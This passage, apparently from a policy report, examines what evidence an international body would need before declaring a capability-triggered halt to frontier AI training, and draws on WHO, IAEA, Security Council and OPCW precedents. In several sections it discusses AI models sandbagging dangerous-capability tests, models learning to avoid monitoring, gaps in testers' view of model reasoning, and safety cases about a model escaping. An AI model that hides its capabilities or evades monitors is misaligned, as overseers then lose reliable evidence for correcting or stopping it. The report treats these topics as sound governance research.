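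The range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models provided no meaningful help with the whole sequence, but better evidence against a very large effect on individual tasks.

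The participants' records suggest why high test scores did not lead to finished work. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. About 40% of the people with AI access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

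Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models make fewer mistakes, specialised tools are available, and people are getting better at using AI. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Scholefield and colleagues report that Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had already argued for such controlled trials because their results might persuade policymakers to pause development. But Hong and colleagues' paper appeared six months after the trial ended, so if an agreement required such a trial before a halt, the evidence would usually come from an older generation of models.

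### How far a result should change a belief

Every test can miss a capability or raise a false alarm, so a declaring body should use a result to revise its estimate of how likely the model is to have the capability, rather than treat the result as conclusive. How much the estimate should change depends on how reliable the test is and how likely the capability seemed beforehand.

Suppose that a declaring body thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has the triggering capability. Its test detects the capability 60% of the time when it is present, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. These inputs are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one:

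- 100 have the capability. The test detects it in 60 and misses it in 40.
- 900 don't have it. The test gives a false alarm for 45 and correctly clears 855.

The test is positive for 105 models, of which 60 have the capability, so a positive result raises the estimate from 10% to about 57%. Of the 895 models that test negative, 40 have the capability, so a negative result lowers the estimate to about 4.5%.

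Suppose that sandbagging halves the detection rate, to 30%. The test then misses 70 of the 100 dangerous models and still clears 855 of the safe ones. After a negative result, the chance that the model has the capability is 70 out of 925, or about 7.6%. The declaring body has learned very little, since it started at 10%. If it doesn't know about the sandbagging, it will wrongly put the chance at 4.5%.

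The starting estimate matters just as much. A government that began at 50% would reach about 92% after a positive result on the original test, and would still be at about 30% after a negative one. Two governments could therefore accept the same result as valid and reasonably disagree about whether the model was dangerous. An agreement also has to settle how high the estimate must be before a halt begins, which is partly a choice about whether it is worse to halt training on a safe model or to continue training a dangerous one.

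Jackson and colleagues describe this kind of updating as a way to combine benchmark results, experts' attempts to make a model misbehave, and real incidents, but they point out that it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers from experts. For a new capability, testers usually have no models known to have it, so they can't directly measure how often their test would detect one. OpenAI's sandbagging experiments provide a partial substitute, because the company knew which model was hiding what.

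### How testers could get better evidence

Outside testers need more access and time. METR had a version of Sol without its usual refusals and could read its raw reasoning, but it thinks no ordinary test before release can establish whether a model has learned to avoid monitoring. Finding that out would require deep access to the company's internal systems. When Apollo tested Astra, it could see the model's reasoning on only two of its three days. The UK's AI Security Institute did not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra during long tasks, and on long simulated hacking tasks up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing.

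Testers also need to be free to publish what they find. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions, but it also warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

Testing during training would give earlier warning and a series of results to compare. If a model's dangerous skills suddenly seemed to disappear while related skills kept improving, testers would have a reason to look for sandbagging. To check Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging and refusals, Anthropic had another AI model grade a random sample of 1,000 test records, which included records from two partly trained versions of the model. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without revealing this in its reasoning. Thezvi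 expects that assumption to fail just when models become most dangerous, and OpenAI's later results with Astra support his concern.

A lower score doesn't prove sandbagging, however. Astra scored 0% on the protein test that OpenAI is retiring, while Sol, the older model, scored 7.6%. The scores alone can't show whether Astra was worse at the task, tried less hard or was a poor match for a flawed test.

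Having separate teams run the same test helps reveal errors by either one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave a pre-release version of Astra the virology test that OpenAI had used. Excluding questions the model refused to answer, SecureBio reported a score of 57.8%, which is within OpenAI's range of 55.8% to 63.1%. In the worked example, a positive result from a second, independent test would raise the estimated probability that the model has the capability from 57% to 94%, and a second negative result would lower it from 4.5% to 1.9%. But if a model can fool both tests in the same way, the second negative result would barely lower the estimate. The second team should therefore design its own tasks as well as repeat the first team's.

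Data from real use can show how models behave outside designed tests. OpenAI approximated such data by replaying its employees' past tasks. In that experiment, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. The simulation was fairly realistic. When another AI model had to pick the real record from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

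Records of real use would be especially useful for a trigger based on automated AI research, because they show how much of a company's work its models do and how often people have to step in. They would be much less useful for a biological weapons trigger, because ordinary customers' conversations reveal little about what a determined attacker could achieve.

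## How strong must the evidence be before a halt is declared?

A declaring body that puts the chance of danger at 57%, as in the worked example above, still has to decide whether that is enough to stop training. The answer depends on the bar, meaning how likely the danger must be before a halt begins. When the evidence is too thin or too contested to support any estimate, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. Training continues if the burden is on the people who want a halt, and stops if it is on developers.

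### Who has to prove what

High test scores are weak evidence of danger, and Righetti (2024) points out in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that making the tests gradually harder may not settle whether a model is dangerous. Leading models had matched PhD students on biology questions that Britain's AI institute designed to be hard to answer with a quick web search, but they did much worse than PhD researchers when the start-up FutureHouse tested whether they could work out why a laboratory procedure had failed. Even if a later model passes that test, a sceptic can still say that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask it.

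Luca Righetti, later a senior author of the Boston laboratory trial, fears that models will soon pass every existing test while officials still find the evidence too weak to justify a pause. He therefore wants experts and decision-makers to agree in advance on tests hard enough to convince them. His ideal test resembles the Boston trial but is closer to a real attempt. Each novice would get $50,000, a secure room fitted out like a garage laboratory, and perhaps three months. Working alone, each would have to find the method, buy the equipment and get past suppliers' identity checks.

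Righetti assumes that whoever wants to impose a costly restriction must justify it. He cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a trial with novices is slow, and it may test for the wrong threshold. One reader objected that many people already have science degrees and access to a basic laboratory, so a model could be dangerous in their hands long before it could coach a complete beginner. Righetti also leaves open whether success by 5% of the novices would be frightening enough, or only success by 50%.

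Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries commonly do. Ideally, a developer would prove that it understands how its system reaches conclusions. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can do this yet and suggest that broader risk assessments might have to serve instead. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If governments enforced the requirement strictly, they might have to stop all frontier training, even of models that have shown no sign of danger.

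OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how the burden of proof can change when a halt starts, or whether it starts at all. If a treaty had used the company's Critical cyber threshold as its trigger and required OpenAI to show that the capability was absent, the "cannot rule out" warning of 7 August would have started a halt. If the treaty had instead required someone to show that the capability was present, the halt would have started 25 days later, with the formal finding. Had the later tests also been inconclusive, training would have stayed stopped under the first rule and continued under the second.

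The burden of proof also affects how fast evidence arrives. If a company can keep training until someone proves danger, it gains from every week of delay, and it controls access to the model, the records and the staff. If it must instead show safety before it can resume, it has good reason to cooperate quickly, although it may offer only favourable evidence. A capability-triggered agreement could divide the burden by requiring testers to show that a model has met an agreed warning sign, such as passing a demanding test, and then requiring the developer to show why training should continue.

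### How high to set the bar

The standard of evidence should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let H be the loss from a halt that turns out to be unneeded, and D the loss that a needed halt prevents, minus the loss the halt itself causes. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous.

If the declaring body orders a halt, there is a probability of 1 − p that it was unneeded, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × H. If it lets training continue, the expected cost of missing a danger is p × D. A halt is the better choice when:

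p × D > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + D) > H, so the body should halt when **p > H / (H + D)**. Doctors use an equivalent rule to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis.

If D is nineteen times H, the bar is 1/20, or 5%, and if D and H are equal, it is 50%. The table applies three possible bars to the estimates from the earlier example, in which the declaring body started with an estimate of 10%.

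| Loss averted (D) | Bar | Before testing (10%) | After a positive test (57%) | After a negative test (4.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 × H | 5% | Halt | Halt | Continue |
| Equal to H | 50% | Continue | Halt | Continue |
| One third of H | 75% | Continue | Continue | Continue |

With a 5% bar, training would have to stop until a test brought the estimate down, so a low bar has much the same effect as putting the burden of proof on developers. A low bar also makes test errors more important. If the model had been sandbagging as the earlier example assumed, the true chance of danger after a negative test would be 7.6%, which is above the bar, and the body would be wrong to let training continue.

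Governments will disagree about H and D even if they accept the formula. Suppose two governments both think a six-month halt would halve the expected damage from a dangerous model. The first estimates that damage at $1 trillion, so the halt would save $500 billion. It puts the cost of the halt at $100 billion, which makes D $400 billion and the bar 20%. The second government's companies lead the industry, so it puts the cost at $300 billion. It also estimates the damage at only $800 billion, of which the halt would save $400 billion. Its D is therefore $100 billion and its bar is 75%. At an estimate of 57%, the first would vote to halt and the second would vote against, though neither would have made a reasoning error. If the second government thought the halt would save less than $300 billion, it would oppose stopping even if it were certain the model had the capability.

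Governments disagree partly because a country in the lead loses more by stopping. They may also differ on how to value harm to foreigners or future generations, and on whether developers outside the agreement would build the same system anyway, in which case a halt would prevent less harm.

There is no accepted method for settling the factual part. Nuclear engineers can break an accident down into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine them, as an American study of reactor safety did in 1975. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works when engineers can say in advance how a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI model. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are.

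Negotiators would do better to bargain over the evidence threshold once, before any model is close to it, than to reargue the trade-offs in every case. They could also define it as a test result, such as completing half of an agreed set of tasks, because scientists can check that but may never agree whether the chance of danger is 18% or 22%.

### Safety cases

If the burden falls on developers, the usual proposal is that they meet it with a safety case. Safety-critical industries have long used such documents, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A developer might claim, for example, that a model cannot escape during the next training run. The developer would support this with narrower claims, for instance that the test environment has no route to the internet and that monitors would catch an attempt to find one. Each narrower claim would need its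 own evidence, such as the results of a team that tried to break out.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

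The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability is the easiest of these safety arguments to support with today's tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says it relies on two premises, that a model that doesn't show a capability in testing probably can't use it to do harm, and that testers will see precursors before a dangerous capability develops. Deliberate underperformance undermines the first premise, and a sudden jump in ability would undermine the second. Once testers have confirmed the triggering capability, a developer can no longer argue that the model lacks it. To resume training, the developer would usually have to argue that its controls are strong enough or that the model is trustworthy, and the evidence for both is weaker. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests that later safety cases might use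 mathematical models or formal proofs, but no one can yet produce these for a frontier model.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for requiring structured safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning continues, which would put the burden on the team that wants to train. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases safety guidelines for AI training"), a Chinese news report by 卜, describes several checks on that team in the company's guidelines. Another employee looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must immediately start the process of pausing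 every affected run.

The individual veto sets a low bar for stopping, since one unconvinced reviewer is enough. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is unsure whether the plan would be enough but thinks that, if fully implemented, it would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

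### Can anyone judge a safety case?

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) criticises schemes in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it fails to do so. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He also thinks these schemes would stop companies too late.

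Without an accepted theory, he expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgments about long, complicated documents. The risk might be high even if auditors had no clear evidence of it, and there would be strong pressure to let development continue. Dangerous work could then carry on with official approval. Vague standards would also let auditors favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

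This is a serious problem for any agreement that ends a halt when a developer produces a good enough safety case. The parties might have a clear test for whether a model has the triggering capability but no comparable test for whether training has become safe again.

The best reply comes from Westover's colleague Lifland, in response to Amodei's proposal that governments be able to block dangerous training and releases. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving governments this power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. OpenAI also expects that interpreting shared safety standards will require some judgment.

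Lifland's reply justifies taking the decision away from the company, but it doesn't show how an auditor should make it. Westover's preferred policy only partly avoids this problem. His stopgaps, such as banning the use of any model less than six months old for AI research, wouldn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. But in the longer run, he wants governments to make "holistic judgements" about the right pace of progress.

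The practical effect of his objection depends on what auditors must do with cases they cannot properly assess. If they had to reject such cases, the lack of a theory would lead to long halts rather than false approvals. Westover thinks commercial pressure would prevent auditors from being so strict, and he could be right, given that the companies have revised their own thresholds. Auditors would still have to rely on judgment rather than measurement, but drafters could reduce the pressure on them by requiring a convincing case for approval, not merely the absence of a proven flaw, and by making them publish their reasons.

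### Weak evidence for a short hold, strong evidence for a long halt

An agreement could set different standards of evidence for different responses, allowing less disruptive ones on weak evidence and reserving more disruptive ones for strong evidence. The table shows how this might work with the same invented figures, assuming the two tests are independent.

| Evidence | Estimated chance of danger | Response |
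|---|---|---|
| An early warning sign | 10% | Full testing; training continues |
| One positive test | 57% | 30-day hold on the model concerned while a second team tests it |
| A second positive test | 94% | Six-month halt for every party |

If the second test were negative, the estimate would fall to about 36%. A declaring body with a 50% bar would then end the hold, while one with a 20% bar would need more reassuring evidence before doing so.

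A shorter hold does not automatically justify a lower bar. If a one-month hold costs a sixth as much as a six-month halt but also averts only a sixth of the loss, the ratio of D to H is the same, and so is the bar. The argument for a lower bar is that the hold gives people time to gather information before someone does something irreversible, such as finishing a more dangerous model that a thief could copy. A hold is much harder to justify if nobody runs new tests during it.

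OpenAI already uses a graduated system for its own models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal activity for every fragment of text it produces. Automated investigators then examine possible problems, using the model's actions and any available reasoning. Only likely violations of critical boundaries go to staff, and under the 30-minute rule the burden of proof then falls on those who want the work to continue. During the hold on its largest training run, OpenAI also gathered evidence by training at a smaller scale and checking how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

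A lower standard of evidence produces more false alarms. If governments tested twenty safe models a year with a test that gave a false alarm 5% of the time, they would expect to impose one unnecessary hold each year. That might be acceptable if the hold delayed one company by a month, but not if it delayed everyone by six months.

International trade law has a rule for acting on incomplete evidence. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, normally requires governments to base import restrictions on a scientific risk assessment. If there is too little evidence for an assessment, Article 5.7 allows a government to restrict imports provisionally based on the relevant information it has. The government must then look for better evidence and review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time".

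Two disputes between the United States and Japan show how these conditions work. Japan required exporters to test pest treatments separately on each variety of certain fruits. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan could not rely on Article 5.7, because it had neither sought the necessary information nor reviewed the rule within a reasonable time. In 2003 the Appellate Body rejected Japan's use of Article 5.7 to restrict American apples over a plant disease called fire blight. Scientists had already studied the disease extensively, and the Appellate Body held that remaining uncertainty was not the same as insufficient evidence.

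The duty to investigate would be worth copying in an AI agreement, since it would stop a government from calling for a hold and then not checking whether it was needed. But an AI agreement would need a fixed date for each review instead of the vague deadline. Japan's rule had been subject to the existing agreement for four years when the final decision came in 1999, and a four-year hold could cover several generations of AI models. An AI agreement would also need a way to compel access to evidence, because a government can commission research on a plant disease, but most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company that built it.

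### What a written standard has to specify

Many of these disputes would be easier to resolve if the parties wrote down their answers before a model came close to the trigger. A usable standard would cover at least five points:

1. **Accepted kinds of evidence.** The parties should list the tests that count, the pass mark for each, and the treatment of refusals and cheating. They should also decide whether incidents, company records and employees' testimony can support a finding. Pass marks will be partly arbitrary. Righetti notes that OpenAI once treated an expert score of 8 out of 10 on biology tasks as a sign of increased concern, while admitting that it had chosen the number fairly arbitrarily.
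2. **Replication.** A long halt could require positive results from two teams that designed their tasks separately. The second team needs a deadline and guaranteed access, or a developer could prevent a finding simply by delaying it. Some evidence will be too slow to repeat, such as an eight-week laboratory trial, so the standard should also say when one result is enough.
3. **Secret evidence.** Publishing a successful weapons test could help an attacker, and publishing a model's inner workings could help a competitor. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation that public auditors with security clearance handle the tests that concern critical risks. An agreement could let cleared experts from every party examine the full evidence and publish a joint summary. If one government refuses to share its evidence, the others need to know whether they may disregard it.
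4. **Dissent.** OpenAI's individual veto makes stopping easy, while the five votes out of seven in the opening example make it harder. Whatever the voting rule, dissenters should publish their reasons and say what further result would change their minds, which would tell testers what to do next.
5. **The default when evidence remains unclear.** If a hold simply lapses, a developer can wait it out. If it renews itself indefinitely, a weak suspicion can become a permanent ban. One solution is to make the default depend on the cause of the uncertainty. The hold would continue if the developer had withheld access or records. If the developer had cooperated fully and the tests were still inconclusive, it would end on a fixed date unless the declaring body voted to renew it.

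## How do existing international bodies declare emergencies and violations?

Governments already let several international bodies declare emergencies or find violations on incomplete evidence. The World Health Organization (WHO) accuses nobody of wrongdoing when it declares an outbreak an international emergency, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it finds that a country has broken its nuclear commitments. An AI agreement would need both kinds of decision. Confirming that a model has met a capability trigger is like declaring an emergency, because the company has usually broken no rule by training it. Finding that a party kept training during a halt is like finding a violation.

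### Health emergencies

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak qualifies, after consulting the affected country. A committee of outside experts gives advice, but the Director-General does not have to follow it. The Director-General can then issue temporary recommendations, which are not legally binding and lapse after three months unless extended.

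The most recent declaration was also one of the fastest. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an outbreak of a rare form of Ebola that has no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's Director-General declared an emergency within two days, before any committee had met. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons. Congo had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, but eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two people who had travelled from Congo were ill in Uganda's capital. He inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than the count, so he treated the gaps in the data as a reason to act. A rule that required more confirmed cases would have made him wait. The committee agreed with him when it met on 19 May, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

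Earlier decisions took anywhere from a week to four and a half months.

| Outbreak | First official report | Emergency declared | Interval | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 flu | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 days | In favour |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | In favour, at its first meeting in August |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | Split, then in favour a week later |
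| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days | Against in June; nine to six against in July |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | In favour, after the declaration |

Critics accused the WHO of overreacting to H1N1. In June 2009 it raised its pandemic alert, which was separate from its emergency declaration, to the highest level, and this activated some governments' contracts to buy vaccine. The flu was mild for most people, and several countries had far more vaccine than they could use. The WHO had kept the committee members' names secret, and journalists found that some experts who had helped write its earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from drug companies. An independent review led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it criticised the secrecy. The charge of overreaction is hard to settle because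 laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, while researchers later estimated that the virus had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

In 2014 the WHO made the opposite mistake, declaring the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency only after countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails and documents showing that officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. A review panel chaired by Barbara Stocking judged the delay unjustifiable. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

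The WHO's COVID-19 committee split almost evenly on 22 and 23 January 2020. Some members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because they had no intermediate level of alert to recommend. Over the next week, confirmed cases rose from under 600 to more than 7,800, and the committee advised declaring an emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January. It was more critical of governments, many of which spent February waiting to see what would happen. An earlier declaration might have changed little if governments had responded to it in the same way.

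In 2022, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an international emergency against the majority view of his emergency committee. He had the power to do this, and it prevented a divided committee from blocking action. It also left the decision to one official, which governments tolerate partly because his recommendations don't bind them.

Governments have since added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", through the 2024 amendments reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. The disease must have spread widely across several countries, overwhelmed their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require a faster and broader international response. Because a high risk is enough, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before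 the worst harm occurs. The 2026 Ebola outbreak did not meet the criteria. The amendments took effect in September 2025, according to allAfrica's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*, though the United States had rejected them in July. Governments turned down a proposal for a lower "early action alert", so the WHO still has no formal level for an outbreak that is worrying but not yet an emergency.

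The fast declaration in 2026 did not contain the outbreak. The WHO had asked the affected countries to trace contacts, isolate patients and screen departing travellers, and had advised other countries against closing their borders. By August Uganda had gone more than a month without a new case, but the committee found the outbreak's continuing growth in Congo "of grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In November the WHO (2026) put the toll at more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. The declaration may still have saved many lives, since nobody knows how the epidemic would have developed without it.

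### Nuclear violations

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and record-keeping meant to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the procedure for violations under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute. Inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board decides whether the country is in "non-compliance", calls on it to remedy the violation, and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board can take these three steps together or one at a time. It decides by a simple majority of the votes cast, and no country has a veto.

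Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the IAEA's process for reporting non-compliance as, in theory, "clear, straightforward, and automatic". New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues that the Board must report non-compliance because the Statute says it "shall". But the Statute doesn't define non-compliance or set a deadline, so the Board has a lot of room to delay. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

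| Case | First evidence | Finding | Vote on the finding (for–against–abstaining) | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's secret nuclear work | August 2002 | September 2005 | 22–1–12 | February 2006 (27–3–5) |
| Syria's suspected reactor | April 2008 | June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Same vote |
| Iran's undeclared sites | 2018 | June 2025 | 19–3–11 | September 2026 (23–3–8) |

The first case began when an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. By late 2003 the IAEA had documented repeated failures to declare nuclear material and activities. Its Board delayed a vote while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Tehran, and voted only after Iran resumed work it had suspended as part of the talks. After the Board referred the case, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. The IAEA did not issue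 its final assessment of Iran's suspected past weapons work until December 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and the following April the United States gave the IAEA intelligence indicating that it had been a nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused further access. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and its Board found Syria in non-compliance two weeks later. Russia voted against the finding, arguing that a destroyed building posed no threat to international peace. The Security Council took no action.

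The later Iranian case concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) dates the investigation to 2018. The Board passed several resolutions demanding cooperation, then asked the agency for a full assessment, which member states received on 31 May 2025. Twelve days later, the Board voted on the resolution printed in IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It based its finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material, without needing proof that Iran was building a bomb. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. An AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to give inspectors access as a violation in itself, so that a party could not avoid an adverse finding by hiding the evidence.

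The Board deferred its report to the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in. The IAEA (2026) says it stopped inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors. After another resolution in November, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

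Reporting Iran to the Council required a separate vote, which took place on 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding. By then the IAEA could no longer account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks it had estimated the stock at 440.9 kg, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency knew less about Iran's programme than it had before the finding, mainly because of the war.

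Russia, China and Iran complained in a joint statement that the IAEA's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could veto any action by the Council.

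### The Security Council and the Iran "snapback"

The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it first determines that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". It can then order sanctions or authorise force. The Charter doesn't define these terms, require expert advice or set a deadline. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

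The UN Security Council can act quickly when its five permanent members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it began, 2 August 1990, and imposed sanctions four days later. When they disagree, the Council may not act even on strong evidence. The United States and China both have a veto, so an AI halt that required an ordinary Council decision could not bind either of them against its will.

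The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the effect of the veto. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions but let any country in the deal file a complaint of "significant non-performance". Unless the Council then adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they would return automatically, a process diplomats called the snapback. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no member could veto their return.

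Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint against Iran with the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025, which meant that sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. On 19 September, only four members voted to do so, with nine against and two abstaining. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. If the same nine countries had needed to pass new sanctions instead, they would have had enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal, so it would almost certainly have failed.

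The snapback also had weaknesses. The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and claimed that it still had the right to complain. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The rules were not clear enough about who could start the process once a party had left. In 2025 Russia and China argued that the European complaint was also invalid and refused to recognise the restored sanctions. Powerful countries can still refuse to carry out a decision that an automatic rule prevents them from vetoing.

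The snapback applied to Iran, so Russia and China gave up their power to protect another country from sanctions but did not put their own programmes at risk. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would each have to accept an automatic halt to training at their own leading companies, which is a much larger concession.

### Who used chemical weapons in Syria?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans chemical weapons. In 2014 it sent a fact-finding mission to Syria, which could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint team from the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, disputed the team's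 methods and vetoed the renewal of its mandate, which expired that November.

Other governments then turned to the OPCW's own conference of member states, where decisions need a two-thirds majority and no country has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify attackers, through a new Investigation and Identification Team. Russia argued that this went beyond the treaty and usurped a power of the Security Council. Supporters replied that the treaty already made the conference responsible for compliance, and that naming an attacker was different from punishing one.

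In its first report, published in April 2020, the new team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force was responsible for three attacks in March 2017. A year later the conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The investigators had identified who was responsible despite Russia's opposition, but it took three years, and the penalty was mild compared with the offence.

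### Lessons for an AI agreement

The precedents differ in how easily one country can block a decision and in how much the decision compels anyone to do.

| Procedure | What it takes | Can one country block it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO emergency | The Director-General's decision | No | Non-binding recommendations |
| IAEA non-compliance | A majority of votes on the Board | No | A demand to comply, a report to the Security Council and possible loss of IAEA assistance |
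| OPCW suspension | Two thirds of votes cast | No | Loss of rights within the organisation |
| Ordinary Security Council decision | Nine of 15 votes | Yes, if it is a permanent member | Binding sanctions or authorised force |
| Snapback | One valid complaint, unless the Council votes to keep sanctions lifted | No | Binding sanctions return |

Where no single country can block a decision, the consequences are usually mild, probably because governments are more willing to give up control over decisions that affect them little. A capability-triggered halt would have to be as quick as a WHO declaration and as binding as a Security Council resolution, and of these procedures only the snapback came close to being both.

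Separating fact-finding from the political decision helps preserve the findings. The first Syria team's published finding remained on record after Russia ended the team's mandate. In an AI agreement, testers could publish a finding before governments voted on a halt, so that any government voting against it would have to explain why. Testers could still be accused of bias, however. Iran objected to the Board's votes and also called the IAEA's reporting "politically influenced". Separation can also cause delay. In 2003, the Board had a detailed record of Iran's failures but waited almost two more years to act on it. A deadline for the vote would address this.

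An AI agreement could use defaults the way the snapback does. A confirmed test result could start a halt automatically after, say, 14 days unless a large majority voted against it. A government that wanted training to continue would then have to win over the others and could not simply refuse to agree. Who can start the process matters much more under such a rule, because a party that can do so alone can stop a rival's training with a weak complaint. Requiring a positive result from an agreed test, rather than one government's allegation, would reduce that risk.

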